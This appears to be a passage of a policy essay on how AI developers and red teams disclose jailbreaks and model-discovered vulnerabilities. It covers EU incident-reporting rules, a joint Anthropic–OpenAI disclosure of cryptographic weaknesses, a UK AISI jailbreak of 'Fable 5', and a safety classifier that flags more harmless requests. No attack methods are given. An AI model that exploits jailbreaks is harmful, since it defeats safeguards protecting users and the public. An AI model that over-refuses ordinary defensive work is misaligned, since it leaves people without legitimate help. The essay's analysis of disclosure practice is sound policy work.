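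The EU's AI Act applies more directly to the largest models, whose providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that led to such harm would count, but one found in a test normally would not.

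A red team that finds a severe jailbreak before any attacker does will therefore seldom have a clear duty under these laws to tell a government. A new duty could cover this case by requiring developers to report confirmed jailbreaks above a certain severity. Developers are better able than individual researchers to judge whether a finding meets a legal threshold.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

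In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before telling the public and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

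Telling the government first makes more sense here than for a jailbreak, because no single vendor can repair a weakness in the underlying mathematics. Banks, software makers and public agencies all have to replace the affected systems, and the US government sets many of the standards they use. The finders were also the models' developers, so telling officials early did not bypass anyone who could have fixed the problem.

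A public warning is also more useful, because organisations can act on it by moving to the newer post-quantum standards, which the companies say don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

The finding stayed secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government and the companies began their discussions in the summer. This suggests that a small group can keep even a very valuable finding confidential while it prepares a response. But separate teams had made similar progress, and Google had also told officials of some progress, so others will probably find these weaknesses eventually. The joint statement notes that American companies are not the only ones doing such research.

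According to VandeHei, the administration responded to the companies' openness by asking them to pause this line of research, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused it. A developer that reports early may therefore be asked to do much more than keep the finding secret.

The public warnings were confusing. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA separately warned of "a significant threat" to the systems that keep sensitive information safe, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true of a weakness that will matter greatly in a few years, but readers lacked the details to reconcile them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay,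 2026) reports that conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

Withholding the algorithm's name had a drawback too, because an organisation that doesn't know which of its systems are affected can't easily decide which to replace first. Bitcoin owners, for example, couldn't tell from the statement whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures was affected. The companies evidently thought the name would help attackers more than defenders, but outsiders can't check that judgement.

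### What the public can learn without the method

Canadian guidance from ISED suggests that evaluators give developers detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, and share sensitive material with trusted bodies such as governments under suitable controls. The public should get enough information to understand the results, but nothing that would help someone misuse the model. A public notice about a jailbreak can safely include more than developers usually publish.

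Public disclosure can start with the fact that the jailbreak exists. On the day Fable 5 was released, Xander Davies of UK AISI announced the institute's jailbreak of the model in a post that described how far the attack went and how long it took, but not the method. SiliconANGLE then suggested that the export controls stemmed from this jailbreak, although *The Wall Street Journal* had traced them to Amazon's report. Giving each finding a reference number, like those used for software flaws, would make such mix-ups less likely.

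The severity grade should come with its main evidence. Without seeing any prompts, the public could learn that GPT-5.5 found the same flaws as Fable 5. The notice should also state who assigned the grade and whether they had read the full report. In June, Sacks and Anthropic gave opposite accounts of a document that almost no independent expert had seen, so readers had little basis for judging between them except trust. Two or three outside experts could have read it under an NDA and published a joint opinion within days.

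A notice needs both the date of the first report and the date of the fix to show how long the fix took. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 case starts with the government's order rather than Amazon's report. Amazon must have told Anthropic between June 9 and June 11, so the fix took about 19 to 21 days.

The notice should also describe the problems the fix causes for users. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the new classifier diverts ordinary defensive work to a weaker model, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests but did not say how many more. Without that figure, the public can't judge whether blocking a minor jailbreak justified the additional false flags.

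Developers could publish summary statistics for jailbreaks that are too sensitive to describe individually, but simple averages can mislead. Suppose a developer fixes eight jailbreaks in ten days each and leaves two open for 200 days. An average that counts only completed fixes is ten days and leaves out the two worst cases. A count of severe jailbreaks still open after 45 days would reveal them.

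Anyone who reports totals should also report how much effort testers spent looking. If testers find five severe jailbreaks of one model in 10,000 hours and two of another in 200 hours, the second model has fewer known jailbreaks, but testers found them 20 times as fast. Comparing these rates is fair only if the testers were about equally skilled and had similar access.
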